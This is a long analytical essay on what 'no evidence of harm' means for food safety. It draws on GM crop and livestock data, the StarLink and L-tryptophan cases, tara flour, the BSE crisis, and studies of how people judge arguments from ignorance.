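The rat studies and field trials involved thousands of animals and plots at most, while hundreds of millions of people have eaten engineered maize and soya since American farmers first planted them in 1996. Even a severe reaction in one person in a million would affect hundreds of them. But nobody randomly assigned people to eat or avoid these foods, and for most of that time American labels did not show which foods had engineered ingredients.

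The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), the report that led Mark Lynas to declare the debate over, acknowledges this limit. Researchers have methods that give quantitative answers about whether a food will make someone sick tomorrow, but the answer is much less definite on whether eating it for many years will shorten a life by a year or two.

### Disease trends on two continents

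Critics had told the National Academies committee that many chronic diseases became more common after engineered foods came on the market. The campaigner Jeffrey Smith wrote in 2003 that diabetes had increased by 33% between 1990 and 1998, and that nobody had looked for a connection. Engineered maize and soya cannot explain most of that rise, because six of the eight years came before farmers grew them. But Smith's complaint about the lack of research was reasonable, and the committee set out to look for a connection between engineered foods and chronic disease.

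It tested two predictions. If engineered food caused many cases of a disease, the rate of that disease in the United States should have started to climb faster after 1996, and the rate in the United Kingdom or Western Europe, where people eat far less engineered food, should not have done the same.

| Condition | Places and years compared | What the committee found |
|---|---|---|
| Many types of cancer | US and UK, 1975–2011 | Some rose and some fell, with no obvious change after 1996 and no obvious difference between the countries |
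| Breast and cervical cancer | North America and Western Europe, 1980–2010 | Breast cancer rose similarly in both, and cervical cancer rose in neither |
| Coeliac disease | One Minnesota county and the UK | Diagnoses rose in both, starting before 1996 |
| Food allergy | Surveys of US children, 1997–2011, and UK hospital admissions, 1990–2004 | Both rose, at about the same rate |
| Autism | US and UK | Diagnoses rose steeply in both from the early 1990s |
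| Chronic kidney disease | US only, 1988–2012 | Rose from about 12% to 14% of adults by 2004, then changed little |
| Obesity | US only, 1984–2013 | Rose until about 2009, but no faster after 1996 |

The committee found that type 2 diabetes had followed much the same trend as obesity. For these conditions and kidney disease, it had no European data over time, so it could only look for a change in the American trend, which is a weaker test. The allergy comparison is also weak, because one country's data came from a survey about allergies of any severity and the other's from a count of people who went to hospital with dangerous reactions, so the two trends could rise together by coincidence.

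The committee used figures for new cases of cancer instead of deaths, because better treatment can reduce deaths even as the disease becomes more common. But the number of new cases can also rise because doctors look harder for a disease. Coeliac disease is an immune reaction to gluten, a protein in wheat, rye and barley. Among American military personnel, recorded cases rose fivefold between 1999 and 2008, but better blood tests and greater awareness explain some of the increase. No farmer was growing engineered wheat, rye or barley commercially, so people suspected other engineered crops and glyphosate.

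These comparisons would very probably have revealed a large, fast effect. If engineered food had doubled the rate of a common cancer within ten years, the American rate would have risen well above the British trend. A small effect would be harder to detect. Chance is less of a problem here than in the rat studies, since it typically moves the total for a disease with 200,000 new cases a year by only about 450. But other influences on disease rates also change over time. Suppose engineered food had gradually raised the rate of this disease by 5% over fifteen years. By the end, 10,000 more people would fall ill every year, but the rate would have grown by only about a third of a percent annually. Changes in smoking, body weight or screening can easily shift the rate by that much. The British figures correct for such changes only if they happened equally in both countries, and the committee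 acknowledges that something else might have lowered American cancer rates and hidden an effect of the food.

The cancer figures also ended only fifteen years after farmers first planted engineered maize and soya, too early to show cancers that develop slowly. Thirty years have now passed, so repeating the comparison with newer figures would be a better test.

The committee stayed within these limits when it wrote about cancer. It said that the data "do not establish that there is no relationship", and that they do not support claims that engineered food has raised cancer rates. This is a reasonable answer to people who blame the food for a rising disease, but much weaker support for the claim that the food has no long-term effects.

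Researchers can learn more from public records by comparing places within one country. In *Glyphosate exposure and GM seed rollout unequally reduced perinatal health* (2025), the economists Emmett Reynier and Edward Rubin compared births in American counties whose land was more or less suitable for engineered crops, before and after the seeds arrived. They concluded that the seeds and the glyphosate sprayed on them had reduced average birthweight and shortened pregnancies, with the largest effects on babies who were already likely to be small. The method assumes that births in the two kinds of county would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is hard to check, and other researchers should try to repeat the result. The study also concerns people who live near the fields and gives no direct evidence about eating the crops. If the result is correct, the harm comes from the farming system,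 as Hugh Lacey would expect, and comparisons of national disease rates would probably have missed it.

### A hundred billion farm animals

Farm animals eat more engineered maize and soya than people do, and farmers and meat inspectors record how many die or look diseased. *Prevalence and impacts of genetically engineered feedstuffs on livestock populations* (Van Eenennaam and Young, 2014) used American records to compare 1983 to 1994, before engineered feed, with 2000 to 2011, when most feed contained it. The second period covered more than 100 billion animals. Van Eenennaam and Young reasoned that if the feed was bad for the animals, their health and growth should have suffered.

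They found no sign of this. The table compares the last year before engineered feed with the last year in the records.

| Measure | 1995 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Broilers (chickens raised for meat) that died before slaughter | 5% | 3.8% |
| Broiler carcasses that inspectors rejected | 1.79% | 0.87% |
| Kilograms of feed per kilogram of broiler growth | 1.95 | 1.91 |
| Milk per cow per year | 7,461 kg | 9,680 kg |
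| Cells per millilitre of milk, a sign of udder inflammation | 304,000 | 217,000 |

The improvement was not steady. The cell count in milk rose to 322,000 in 2001, while engineered feed was spreading, and the share of cow carcasses that inspectors rejected rose from 2.2% in 1998 to 2.9% in 2003. Both later fell, to 217,000 and 2.2%, while cows were still eating engineered feed, so the feed is unlikely to have caused the increases. The cell counts begin in 1995, too late to compare the trends before and after engineered feed was introduced.

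For the same reason, the improvements don't rule out harm. Van Eenennaam and Young attribute better growth mostly to breeding and management, which could have masked a harmful effect of engineered feed. If engineered feed had killed an extra 0.2% of broilers in 2011, the death rate without it would have been 3.6% instead of 3.8%, and nobody could have told from the records. That 0.2% is about 17 million birds. Comparing these animals with organic ones, which may not eat engineered feed, would remove the effect of time. There were 28.6 million organic broilers in 2011, enough to detect small differences, but organic farms also house and treat their birds differently.

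The 100 billion animals are weaker evidence about slow harms than their number implies, because about 92% were broilers, which live for only 42 to 49 days. Dairy cows have a productive life of about five years, but there were only an estimated 34 million of them. The National Academies note that most livestock die too young to show directly whether the feed shortens life, but consider the data useful because general health and long life tend to go together.

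For fast harms, the broilers are very good evidence, in some ways better than the rat studies. Their feed is about 65% maize and 35% soybean meal, while the rats in most feeding studies ate at most 33% engineered maize. Broilers also grow to sixty times their initial size in seven weeks, so a fault in the diet soon shows. When Young and Van Eenennaam returned to the subject in *Genetically Engineered Feed* (2017), farm animals had been eating engineered crops for about twenty years. A longer record adds more generations of chickens, but each chicken lives for only about seven weeks, which is too short to show harms that develop slowly.

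### StarLink: fifty-one complaints and no answer

Statistics on whole populations would not reveal a food allergy that affects one person in ten thousand. It would be discovered, if at all, through complaints from the people who had it. In the autumn of 2000, Americans made such complaints about StarLink, an engineered maize.

StarLink, an engineered maize, made Cry9C, a bacterial protein that kills insects. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved it in 1998 for animal feed and industrial uses only, according to the agency's *Draft White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein* (2007). Like some allergens, the protein withstood heat and broke down slowly in simulated digestion, and the EPA could not tell whether people would react to it. Farmers never planted StarLink on more than 0.43% of the country's maize land, but grain from different farms gets mixed together.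 In September 2000, tests found StarLink DNA in taco shells. Food companies recalled products, the news spread, and people began to report that they had fallen ill after eating maize.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, investigated 51 of these people. According to its *Investigation of Human Health Effects* (2001), CDC excluded twelve because others at the same meal also had stomach trouble, which suggested an infection, and eleven more because of the nature or timing of their symptoms or because they had another illness. That left 28 people with apparent allergic reactions. The investigators interviewed 24 of them, and 17 gave blood. Of those interviewed, ten had fallen ill within an hour and two had gone into hospital.

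The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then developed a test for IgE antibodies to Cry9C. Its laboratory put the blood serum into small wells coated with the protein and measured how much IgE stuck. For comparison, it also tested serum from six people with many allergies and 21 people who had given blood before anyone grew StarLink. The samples carried only code numbers, so the staff did not know whose serum they were testing. None of the 17 people tested positive. In the first run, their highest reading was 0.107, and a positive result required more than 0.245.

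Nobody could measure how often this test would miss an allergy to Cry9C, because CDC had no serum from a person known to be allergic to it. The same problem arises with any protein new to the diet. The test did detect IgE in every sample from people with known allergies to cats, grass or peanuts, and it reacted strongly to serum from goats that researchers had immunised with Cry9C.

Even if the test detected every true case, 17 negative results would still allow for up to about 16% of such complainants being allergic to Cry9C. If it detected only half of true cases, the figure could be up to about 32%. CDC found no evidence that Cry9C caused the reactions but could not completely rule out that possibility, partly because some people with food allergies have no detectable IgE in their blood.

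Allergists on the panel that reviewed the work for EPA also had doubts. According to GMWatch's *Problems with StarLink allergy study*, one recommended a different laboratory method and two suggested skin-prick tests, like those that had shown that the soybean with a Brazil-nut gene could cause allergic reactions. The campaign site also reports, as a warning sign, that 210 people complained to food companies about allergic reactions to maize products in the two months after the news broke, over five times as many as in the two years before. Publicity explains this more than sixtyfold rise in the monthly rate better than a sudden change in the food does, since people had probably been eating traces of StarLink before the news. The rise also suggests that few people would have connected a reaction with maize without the publicity.

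One complainant got a clearer answer from a test in which neither he nor the staff knew which servings contained the engineered maize (Sutton, Assa'ad and colleagues, 2003, *A negative, double-blind, placebo-controlled challenge to genetically modified corn*). *Study raises doubt about allergy to genetically engineered corn* (Pollack, 2003) reported that the man, who had been one of the more vocal complainants, was not allergic to it. This is the best test for a food allergy, but it settled the question for only one person.

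### What the StarLink panel would not say

In February 2000, months before Cry9C was found in taco shells, the panel of independent scientists that advises EPA on pesticides had said there was no evidence to indicate that the protein "is or is not a potential food allergen". Both halves of that statement were true, but someone could have made the protein sound safe or dangerous by quoting only one of them.

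By November, the FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel had settled on a scale for rating the likelihood that a protein would cause allergy. Its *Assessment of Scientific Information Concerning StarLink Corn* (2000) lists six warning signs, such as resistance to acid, resistance to digestive enzymes and a size typical of allergens. The protein Cry9C showed all six to some degree. The panel would have rated the likelihood high if Cry9C's amino acid sequence had also resembled that of a known allergen. It did not, so the panel rated the likelihood medium, and acknowledged that nobody had definitively shown the criteria to be valid.

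The panel separately judged it improbable that people had eaten enough of the protein to matter. EPA had estimated that 99.9% of Americans were eating less than 57 micrograms of Cry9C a day. Cry9C was therefore a plausible hazard that posed a low risk at the levels in the food supply. The panel added that if maize products contained a highly potent allergen, reactions should appear within a few years. That is reasonable for a potent allergen, but a weak one could cause occasional rashes for much longer before anyone linked them to maize.

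Aventis, the company that sold StarLink, asked in April 2001 for a legal limit of 20 parts per billion in human food. The panel met again in July, when it had CDC's antibody results, and repeated its earlier judgements. *Science Panel Says "StarLink" Protein Is Potential Allergen* (International Information Programs, 2001) reports that the panel could not recommend any limit because it had too little information to be reasonably certain that eating the protein would do no harm. The panel thus accepted that the investigation had confirmed no allergic reactions, but declined to treat this as proof of safety.

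In 2007 EPA proposed to stop the routine testing of maize for Cry9C. In its draft paper, the agency noted that no report between 2001 and 2007 had reliably linked an allergic reaction to the protein. It also estimated that the highest daily intakes had fallen by a factor of about 8,000, from 57 micrograms to 0.007. The second argument is much stronger, because reliable reports are unlikely when doctors have no established test for the allergy and patients do not know that they have eaten the protein. *StarLink Corn* (2002), a risk analysis, had called for valid tests so that surveillance after sale could work, and *Clinical and laboratory investigation of allergy to genetically modified foods* notes that the tools available to the CDC team were limited.

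### The tryptophan outbreak

An outbreak eleven years before StarLink was much easier to recognise because the illness it caused is otherwise very rare. In late 1989, doctors in New Mexico noticed patients with crippling muscle pain and very high numbers of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. The condition became known as eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome. All of the patients had been taking L-tryptophan, an amino acid sold as a food supplement. *Eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome. Results of national surveillance* (1990) reported 1,531 cases and 27 deaths by 10 July 1990, and *Contaminants in L-tryptophan associated with eosinophilia myalgia syndrome* (1993) later gave totals of several thousand cases and 36 deaths.

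Tryptophan is part of almost every protein that people eat, so it has a very long history of safe use, but that history did not cover anything else in the capsules. Six Japanese companies made all the tryptophan sold in the United States, and investigators traced the patients' purchases to the manufacturer. NEJM Clinician (1990) reports that researchers in Oregon compared the brands used by 58 patients and 93 people without symptoms. They found that 98% of the cases involved tryptophan from a single company, which other investigators identified as Showa Denko.

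Showa Denko made tryptophan by fermentation and had recently begun using Strain V, a bacterium engineered to produce more of it. The company had also halved the powdered carbon it used to remove impurities and let part of the product bypass a filter, according to an article cited in Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter. The Los Angeles Times (1990) dated the new strain and the cut in carbon to late 1988 and early 1989, less than a year before doctors recognised the outbreak.

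Health officials in Minnesota tried to find out which change was to blame. *An investigation of the cause of the eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome* reports that the odds of a link with Strain V were six times higher for patients than for people who stayed well, but the data were compatible with anything from slightly lower odds to odds fifty times higher. Patients' tryptophan was also more likely to come from production that used less carbon. The two changes mostly occurred together, with a correlation of 0.78. If half the batches had used the new strain and half had used less carbon, only about one batch in nine would have had one change without the other. With so few of these batches, the researchers had little chance of distinguishing the two possible causes.

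They did find a chemical trace, which they named peak E after how it looked in the laboratory readings. It appeared in nine of the twelve retail lots that patients had used and in three of the eleven that the comparison group had used. This supports contamination as the cause, but three of the patients' lots lacked the peak, and a marker of bad batches need not be the poison itself. CDC's *Analysis of L-Tryptophan for the Etiology of Eosinophilia-Myalgia Syndrome* describes further work on the contaminants by CDC and FDA laboratories.

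The evidence does not settle whether genetic engineering caused this outbreak, which its opponents often cite as one of its disasters, or whether the reduced carbon did, as its defenders say. Strain V may have made a new impurity, the reduced carbon may have let through an old one, or both changes may have been necessary. A manufacturer could in principle test this by brewing tryptophan with the engineered strain and the full amount of carbon, but researchers would still need to know which impurity to look for. The outbreak therefore does not show that engineering a bacterium makes its products dangerous, but it is wrong to say that no product of an engineered organism has ever been linked to serious harm.

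If the contaminant had caused 36 fatal heart attacks instead of a strange new syndrome, the deaths would have gone unnoticed among the roughly half a million Americans who were dying of coronary heart disease each year.

### Tara flour

Another acute harm emerged after a product went on sale in 2022, this time from an ingredient that nobody had engineered. That spring the American company Daily Harvest began selling a frozen lentil and leek dish containing tara flour, a protein-rich powder from the seeds of a South American tree. Customers soon reported severe stomach pain, and blood tests showed that some had liver damage. Several had their gallbladders removed. The company recalled the dish in June, after distributing about 28,000 packs, and named tara flour as the cause in July. The FDA eventually counted 393 reports of illness and 133 hospitalizations.

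That is about one reported illness for every 71 packs. If each pack fed one person, a trial in which 300 people ate the dish would have had about a 98% chance of producing at least one case. The true chance was probably higher, because many people don't report illnesses. A modest trial would probably miss a reaction that affects one person in a million, but it could have revealed this harm before the product went on sale if someone had checked the volunteers' livers.

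Food companies have long used tara gum, a thickener from a different part of the same seed, but the gum's record is little evidence that the flour is safe, because the flour contains different substances. Chemists at the University of Mississippi later suggested that baikiain, an unusual amino acid in the flour, might have caused the liver damage. The FDA did not establish exactly how the dish made people ill. People had also complained after drinking another company's smoothie that contained tara, which strengthened the suspicion that tara was the cause.

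In May 2024, the FDA announced that tara flour was not "generally recognized as safe", the standard that lets American companies use an ingredient without prior approval. It found too little safety data and no adequate history of safe use, so it classed the flour as an unapproved food additive. The FDA did not need proof that the flour had caused the outbreak to make this judgement. It could have made the same judgement in 2021, when nobody had reported harm, because there was just as little safety data then.

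### Which harms people report

How often the authorities learn that a food has harmed someone depends on the illness. The table gives invented but plausible figures for two foods that each harm 1,000 people. One causes an unusual illness within a day, and the other causes ordinary heart disease after ten years.

| Step | Strange illness within a day | Heart disease after ten years |
|---|---|---|
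| People harmed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| See a doctor | 90% | 90% |
| Doctor suspects the food | 25% | 0.1% |
| Doctor or patient reports it | 50% | 50% |
| Expected number of reports | About 112 | Fewer than 1 |

The two cases differ in only one step, but that step determines how strong the evidence is. A clean record of a few months would be strong evidence that the first food is safe, while even fifteen years would be very weak evidence for the second.

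The authorities also need to trace the food. Daily Harvest sold mostly online and knew who its customers were, and each bottle of tryptophan could be traced to one of six makers. Nobody could tell who had eaten StarLink, because mills had mixed it with other maize and the labels did not mention it. The 28 people with apparent allergic reactions had eaten foods as varied as taco shells, breakfast cereal and chicken nuggets. People who already have an allergy also cannot learn to avoid an ingredient if it is not on the label.

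Planned monitoring can detect harm better than waiting for complaints. A 2004 National Academies report recommended testing for new allergies after an engineered food went on sale as well as before. The committee found that by 2016 nobody had taken any steps to do so. It acknowledged that the work would be difficult because people eat many proteins at once and any of them could cause a reaction. It suggested comparing regions where people had eaten particular engineered foods for years with regions where they had not. Researchers could predict that allergies to these foods would be no more common in the first group, and then check.

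Finding a slow harm would take more than that, because researchers would need to know what individuals ate and follow their health for decades. The abandoned British scheme to compare supermarket purchases with health trends would have been a step towards this. It would work much better for a food like tara flour, which appeared in a few branded products with known buyers, than for engineered maize and soya in the United States. Those are in so many processed foods that researchers would struggle to find enough people who had eaten none.

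## How people use and understand "no evidence of harm"

When BSE, or "mad cow disease", appeared in British cattle in the 1980s, any harm to people would have taken years to appear. For ten years the government told the public that there was no evidence BSE could pass to humans, that it was most unlikely to pose any risk to them, and that beef was safe to eat, according to the public BSE Inquiry. On 20 March 1996 the Health Secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten young people had a new variant of the fatal brain disease CJD, probably caught from BSE. *Protecting the Public's Health during Novel Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Cummings, 2024) reports that this variant had killed 178 people in Britain by July 2021.

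The first of the three statements was true for most of that time, but officials knew that it did not rule out a risk. Early in 1988 a senior official at the agriculture ministry wrote to colleagues that there was no evidence that people could be infected, "but we cannot say there is no risk". Van Zwanenberg and Millstone quote the note in *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*. It was more informative than what the public heard.

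The second statement came from a working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood. Its February 1989 report also warned that if this judgement was wrong, the implications "would be extremely serious". Six months earlier, Southwood had admitted in a letter that the group based its recommendations "largely on guesswork" and on parallels with CJD and the sheep disease scrapie.

The third went furthest beyond the evidence. In May 1990 the government's advisory committee on these diseases described the risk from eating beef as "minute", but also told policy-makers that they could not categorically say there was none. On 7 June the agriculture minister told the Commons there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe", which presented a small risk as no risk. The committee's word "minute" also went beyond the evidence, since nobody could yet measure the risk. Its members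 later drafted a paper saying that no scientist could guarantee the safety of British beef. An official assured ministers that the "most potentially inflammatory" passages, including that one, had been removed.

### Why silence meant more for scrapie than for BSE

Diseases of this family can take decades to cause symptoms. Suppose 1,000 people had caught BSE at the end of 1986, and the time until they fell ill averaged fifteen years, with a standard deviation of four. About one would have been ill by the end of 1989, and about 23 by January 1994, the date of the Chief Medical Officer's "no evidence whatever" statement. Each year 1 to 1.5 people per million develop ordinary CJD, or roughly 60 to 85 in Britain, so doctors could easily have overlooked 23 extra cases spread over several years. They noticed the real cases largely because the patients were so young. Cummings gives the median age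 at onset as 26 for the new variant and 67 for the usual form.

For the first seventeen months, most doctors could not watch for a human version of the cattle disease because they had never heard of it. The agriculture ministry had ordered its scientists to keep the disease confidential and did not tell the Chief Medical Officer until March 1988, van Zwanenberg and Millstone report.

Brown and colleagues had much better grounds for their 1987 conclusion that scrapie does not infect people. People had long been exposed to scrapie, scientists had studied it closely since the 1940s, and researchers in several countries had looked for a link with CJD. Suppose this work had a 90% chance of revealing human infections if there were any, and the early monitoring for human BSE had a 5% chance. Suppose also that neither could give a false alarm. If the probability that each disease could infect people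 was 10% beforehand, finding nothing would lower it to 1.1% for scrapie but only to 9.5% for BSE.

Even for scrapie, "not transmissible" is slightly too strong. If scrapie caused one in fifty cases of CJD, Britain would have one or two such cases a year, and the studies might have missed them.

Cummings thinks officials should also have used the scrapie record to question their theory of where BSE came from. They believed that cattle had caught scrapie by eating feed made from infected sheep. Cummings's argument is that if scrapie passed so easily to other species through food, people should have caught it too, since they had eaten sheep for centuries. Later tests showed that BSE and scrapie were distinct. But at the time the argument could only have raised a doubt, because a disease that infects cattle easily may not infect people at all.

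Researchers also drew wrong conclusions about other animals from the same record. Nobody had seen scrapie in cats or exotic antelopes, so the ministry's laboratory left both out of its early experiments on which species could catch BSE. A gemsbok, an African antelope, caught BSE in 1987, and vets identified the first case in a domestic cat in 1990. Cummings defends the laboratory's choice because such experiments were slow and expensive, and scientists had to start somewhere. This is a fair defence of choosing which animals to test first, since new results can correct that choice, but a family deciding whether to eat beef needed to know how likely it was that BSE would not behave like scrapie.

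Cats do not catch scrapie, so the sick cat was evidence that BSE could infect species that scrapie could not. This made the comparison with scrapie less reassuring. The BSE Inquiry (2000) found that officials did not conceal such discoveries, but never told the public that their view of the likelihood of human infection had changed. They could still say there was "no evidence" of harm to humans even as the probability of human infection rose.

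### What 879 people made of the phrase

Cummings suspects that officials like the phrase because it is literally true and listeners draw the reassuring conclusion themselves, a step she calls "almost automatic". She takes the public's dismay in 1996 as a sign that many people had drawn that conclusion. But officials had also said outright that beef was safe, and people may simply have believed them.

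Cummings's own study, *Informal Fallacies as Cognitive Heuristics in Public Health Reasoning* (2014), is a better guide to what people infer from the phrase alone. She sent postal questionnaires to 879 adults, each of whom read eight short passages about public health. The questionnaire had three versions, each read by 293 people. The 24 passages covered four kinds of argument. Eight tested the argument from ignorance, so about 293 people judged each of those.

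The passages differed in whether the knowledge base was closed and whether someone had searched it exhaustively. In one, researchers had tested a new asthma drug on several thousand people of different ages in North America and Europe. A committee of independent experts considered all the results and found no evidence that the drug was unsafe. Readers then answered four questions. Two were simple checks, such as whether the drug was for arthritis, which made the task look like a reading test. Another asked whether the drug was safe ("yes", "no" or "don't know"), and the last asked readers to explain that answer.

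The table shows how many people accepted the conclusion that each "no evidence" statement suggested. The conclusions were that the asthma drug was safe and that a local abattoir had not caused the food poisoning outbreak.

| Passage | Closed knowledge base? | Exhaustive search? | Accepted the conclusion | Answered "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapie (real) | Yes | Yes | 71.4% | 22.4% |
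| Asthma drug (invented) | Yes | Yes | 68.4% | 29.6% |
| Engineered foods (real) | Yes | No | 17.6% | 80.3% |
| Dairy additive (invented) | Yes | No | 33.0% | 65.6% |
| Swine flu vaccine (real) | No | Yes | 25.3% | 64.9% |
| Food poisoning (invented) | No | Yes | 16.6% | 83.4% |
| BSE in the late 1980s (real) | No | No | 20.0% | 52.4% |
| Factory effluent (invented) | No | No | 10.3% | 88.0% |

The figure of 17.6% for engineered foods is easy to misuse as a measure of public trust in them. In that passage, researchers had tested the foods extensively over many years, but the scientist who said there was no evidence of harm had not studied the results. Many readers objected to this. One wrote that "since the scientist has not studied the evidence he cannot make a valid argument". Few readers concluded that the foods were dangerous. Four in five answered "don't know", the neutral position that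 the newspapers of 1999 had ignored, and only about 2% gave an answer other than "don't know" or "yes".

Attitudes to engineered foods may still have had some effect. The passage on the dairy additive also described a scientist who had not read most of the research, yet 33% of its readers accepted that the additive was safe, 15 percentage points more than for the engineered food. With 293 readers per passage, that difference is too large to attribute to chance. But people had used the additive for 40 years, so readers may have been responding to its longer record.

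This problem affects the whole study. Each passage had its own topic, so Cummings cannot separate the effect of a poor search from the effect of the topic. Readers of the BSE passage knew how the crisis had turned out, which is probably why 27.6% of them gave an answer other than the suggested conclusion or "don't know", far more than for any other passage. A better-controlled experiment would give everyone the same passage about engineered foods, changing only one sentence to tell half the readers that the scientist had reviewed all the studies.

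Cummings reports that acceptance fell steadily from 71.4% to 33%, 16.6% and 10.3% as the conditions worsened, but the first figure is for a real case and the others are for invented ones. Among the real cases, more people accepted the conclusion about BSE, which met neither condition, than the one about engineered foods, which met one. The significance tests do not help, because Cummings compares some chi-square values with 0.05, a threshold meant for p-values.

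Readers were much more likely to accept the conclusion in the two passages that met both conditions than in the other six. On average, about 70% accepted it when both conditions held, 25% when only the knowledge base was closed, 21% when only the search was exhaustive, and 15% when neither held. Cummings partly attributes the drop to the difficulty of double negatives such as "not unsafe". That seems unlikely, because the asthma passage contained the same double negative, and 68.4% of its readers accepted the conclusion.

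A simpler explanation is that the probabilities multiply. A search can reveal a harm only if the evidence contains it and the searcher finds it, so its chance of doing so is the product of those two chances. If both are 90%, the search has an 81% chance of revealing the harm. If one drops to 10%, the chance is 9%, and if both do, it is 1%. Failing one condition is therefore nearly as bad as failing both, which is roughly how the readers treated it.

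They also gave good reasons. A man with a secondary education compared BSE to asbestosis, which can appear 30 years after someone breathes in asbestos. Another man wrote that the additive's record "suggests safety, but doesn't constitute proof of it". The questionnaire had no suitable box for that view, because it did not ask *how* likely the additive was to be safe.

The sample probably makes the public look more careful than it is. Cummings recruited people mainly in hospitals, shop staff canteens and private health clubs, and two thirds had been to university. Of those who had, 13% accepted the conclusion about engineered foods, compared with 26% of people with a secondary education. For the food poisoning, the figures were 12% and 27%. Gaps this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, although Cummings reports no significant effect of education. University-educated readers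 did not accept the conclusion more often in any of the passages.

The questionnaires also tested how readers judge experts. One passage described leading scientists, each paid a fee by aspirin manufacturers, who found insufficient evidence that aspirin causes Reye's syndrome, a dangerous childhood illness. Although the scientists had considered all the evidence, 62% of readers rated their conclusion "not valid at all". A statement that nobody has found harm will persuade few people if they distrust the scientists who looked for it.

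### Experiments on the strength of the argument

In a 2004 experiment, the psychologists Oaksford and Hahn measured more directly how convincing people find an argument. They showed people short dialogues in which one speaker tried to persuade another, for example that a drug had no side effects. Participants found the argument more convincing when it rested on 50 studies instead of one, and when the listener in the dialogue already leaned towards the conclusion. They also found arguments from positive evidence stronger than arguments from a lack of evidence.

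All three results are in the direction Bayes' theorem predicts. Suppose a harmful drug has a 10% chance of showing its effect in any one study, and studies never give false alarms. One study that finds no harm lowers the probability of harm from 50% to 47%, while fifty independent ones lower it to 0.5%. But comparing one study with fifty is a crude test, because the difference is hard to miss.

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate arguments from 0 to 10. The four topics included cloning and the privatisation of public transport. Arguments that cited a reliable source, such as a research body, scored 5.58 on average, while those that cited a poor one, such as passers-by in a television interview, scored 3.21. The other effects were real but tiny. Positive arguments scored 4.53 and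 negative ones 4.27, and scores rose from 4.32 to 4.47 when the listener's prior belief was stronger. The negative version of the transport argument was that privatisation was *not* beneficial, which is only loosely comparable to a search that found no harm.

A second experiment, with 72 students, tested whether people consider how complete a source is. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a staff picnic whose organiser says that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". If nobody has replied yet, this means nothing, but if everyone has replied, Smith is coming. The more people have replied, the more confident one can be that he is coming.

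The students judged arguments based on a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and a newspaper archive. Some arguments had the same form as the textbook fallacy that ghosts exist because nobody has shown that they don't, but students did not always rate these as weak. They gave a rating of 6.16 to the conclusion that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not say it was missing, but only 4.0 to the conclusion that it was missing because the catalogue did not say it was there. An argument's strength evidently depended on its source as well as its logical form. However, the researchers did not measure how complete the students thought each source was, so topic and completeness are as hard to separate here as in Cummings's study.

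People also seem to notice whether an absence is surprising. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017), by Hsu and colleagues, describes two experiments that varied how expected an absence was. Participants judged whether an event was possible but had not happened yet, or never happened. Their judgements were consistent with a simple Bayesian model, in which an absence is stronger evidence when it was less likely to occur by chance.

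For example, if we would expect a harmful food to have led to an average of ten reports of illness by now, the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000. If we would expect an average of only 0.1 reports, the chance of seeing none is about 90%.

These experiments support the Bayesian account of which arguments people find stronger. They are weaker evidence that people adjust their beliefs by the right amount, because the researchers in the two Cardiff studies did not ask participants for the probabilities needed to calculate that amount. The participants also had the relevant facts in front of them, while people who heard the government's statements on BSE often did not.

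### What a better statement would include

Officials often give the public recommendations without the evidence behind them. In *Public health reasoning*, Cummings (2013) blames this on a mistaken belief that people without expert knowledge cannot judge an argument. Her results suggest that many people can use this evidence and that it need not alarm them. About 70% accepted the reassuring conclusion when they learned that the search for evidence had been long and thorough.

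Readers therefore need to know what researchers examined, for how long, and what they could have missed. In the spring of 1988, an official could have said that nobody had reported a human case of BSE, but that none would be expected yet even if people could catch it, because the disease had been identified less than two years earlier and related diseases could take decades to cause symptoms. This would have been as truthful as saying there was "no evidence" of harm, and people would have been much less likely to take it to mean "safe".

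The same approach works for an engineered food. A regulator could say that rats ate NK603 maize for two years and that researchers attributed no tumours to it. The regulator should add that the study would probably have missed a rise in a rare tumour from 1% to 5%, and that nobody has tracked the health of people who eat the maize over decades.

Single adjectives are a poor substitute for this information. "No evidence whatever" suggests a very thorough search, though in 1994 the problem was a lack of time. Readers cannot tell from Donaldson and May's phrase, "no current evidence", whether to expect new findings next month or in thirty years. Saying that science is never certain is no better, because that applies equally to every food. Naming a particular gap in knowledge is more useful. *The Pragmatics and the Normativity of Ignorance Attributions* points out that when researchers state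 what is unknown, they also imply that the question is important and that somebody could answer it.

A statement should also make the comparison clear. In January 2012, a British expert group found no evidence that PIP breast implants carried a higher risk of breast cancer than *other silicone gel implants*. In May, Ireland's Chief Medical Officer, quoted by Cummings, said there was no evidence of an increased risk of cancer for women with the implant. The second statement covers every kind of cancer and doesn't specify whether the comparison is with other implants or with none.

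People also need to know when safety depends on precautions. From November 1989 the government banned the cattle organs it considered riskiest from human food, and its assurances about beef depended on abattoirs removing them properly. The BSE Inquiry found that some statements did not explain this. Officials should also date their estimates and announce any changes to them, as they should have done after the cat fell ill in 1990.

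Officials may fear that such candour will cause panic, and in 1988 they also feared for beef exports. But false reassurance also does harm. According to a summary by the Health Foundation, the Inquiry concluded that the government had not lied, but that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake that left the public feeling betrayed. It recommended openness about risks even when they seem unlikely.

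Headline writers also tend to leave out long explanations, so the main limitation should be in the same sentence as the reassurance. For example, "No human cases so far, but it is too early to expect any" is short enough to quote whole. None of these experiments tested whether such wording would help. Researchers could test it by giving half of a group the January 1994 statement as it stood and the other half the same statement with the incubation period added, then asking everyone how likely they think it is that BSE could infect people.

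## How food law treats missing evidence

Food laws set a default for whether companies may sell a new food while evidence about its safety is missing. A law may bar the food until the seller has shown that it is safe, or allow it until an official can give a reason to stop its sale.

When evidence is missing, the law's default determines who must act, but it isn't evidence about whether the food is safe. Suppose 10 of 100 new foods are harmful and nobody has tested any of them. If the law lets companies sell all 100, ten harmful foods reach the shops. If it bars all 100, people go without 90 harmless ones. Under either law, the chance that a given food is harmful is still 10%. Similarly, a court that acquits a defendant for lack of proof has not found the defendant innocent.

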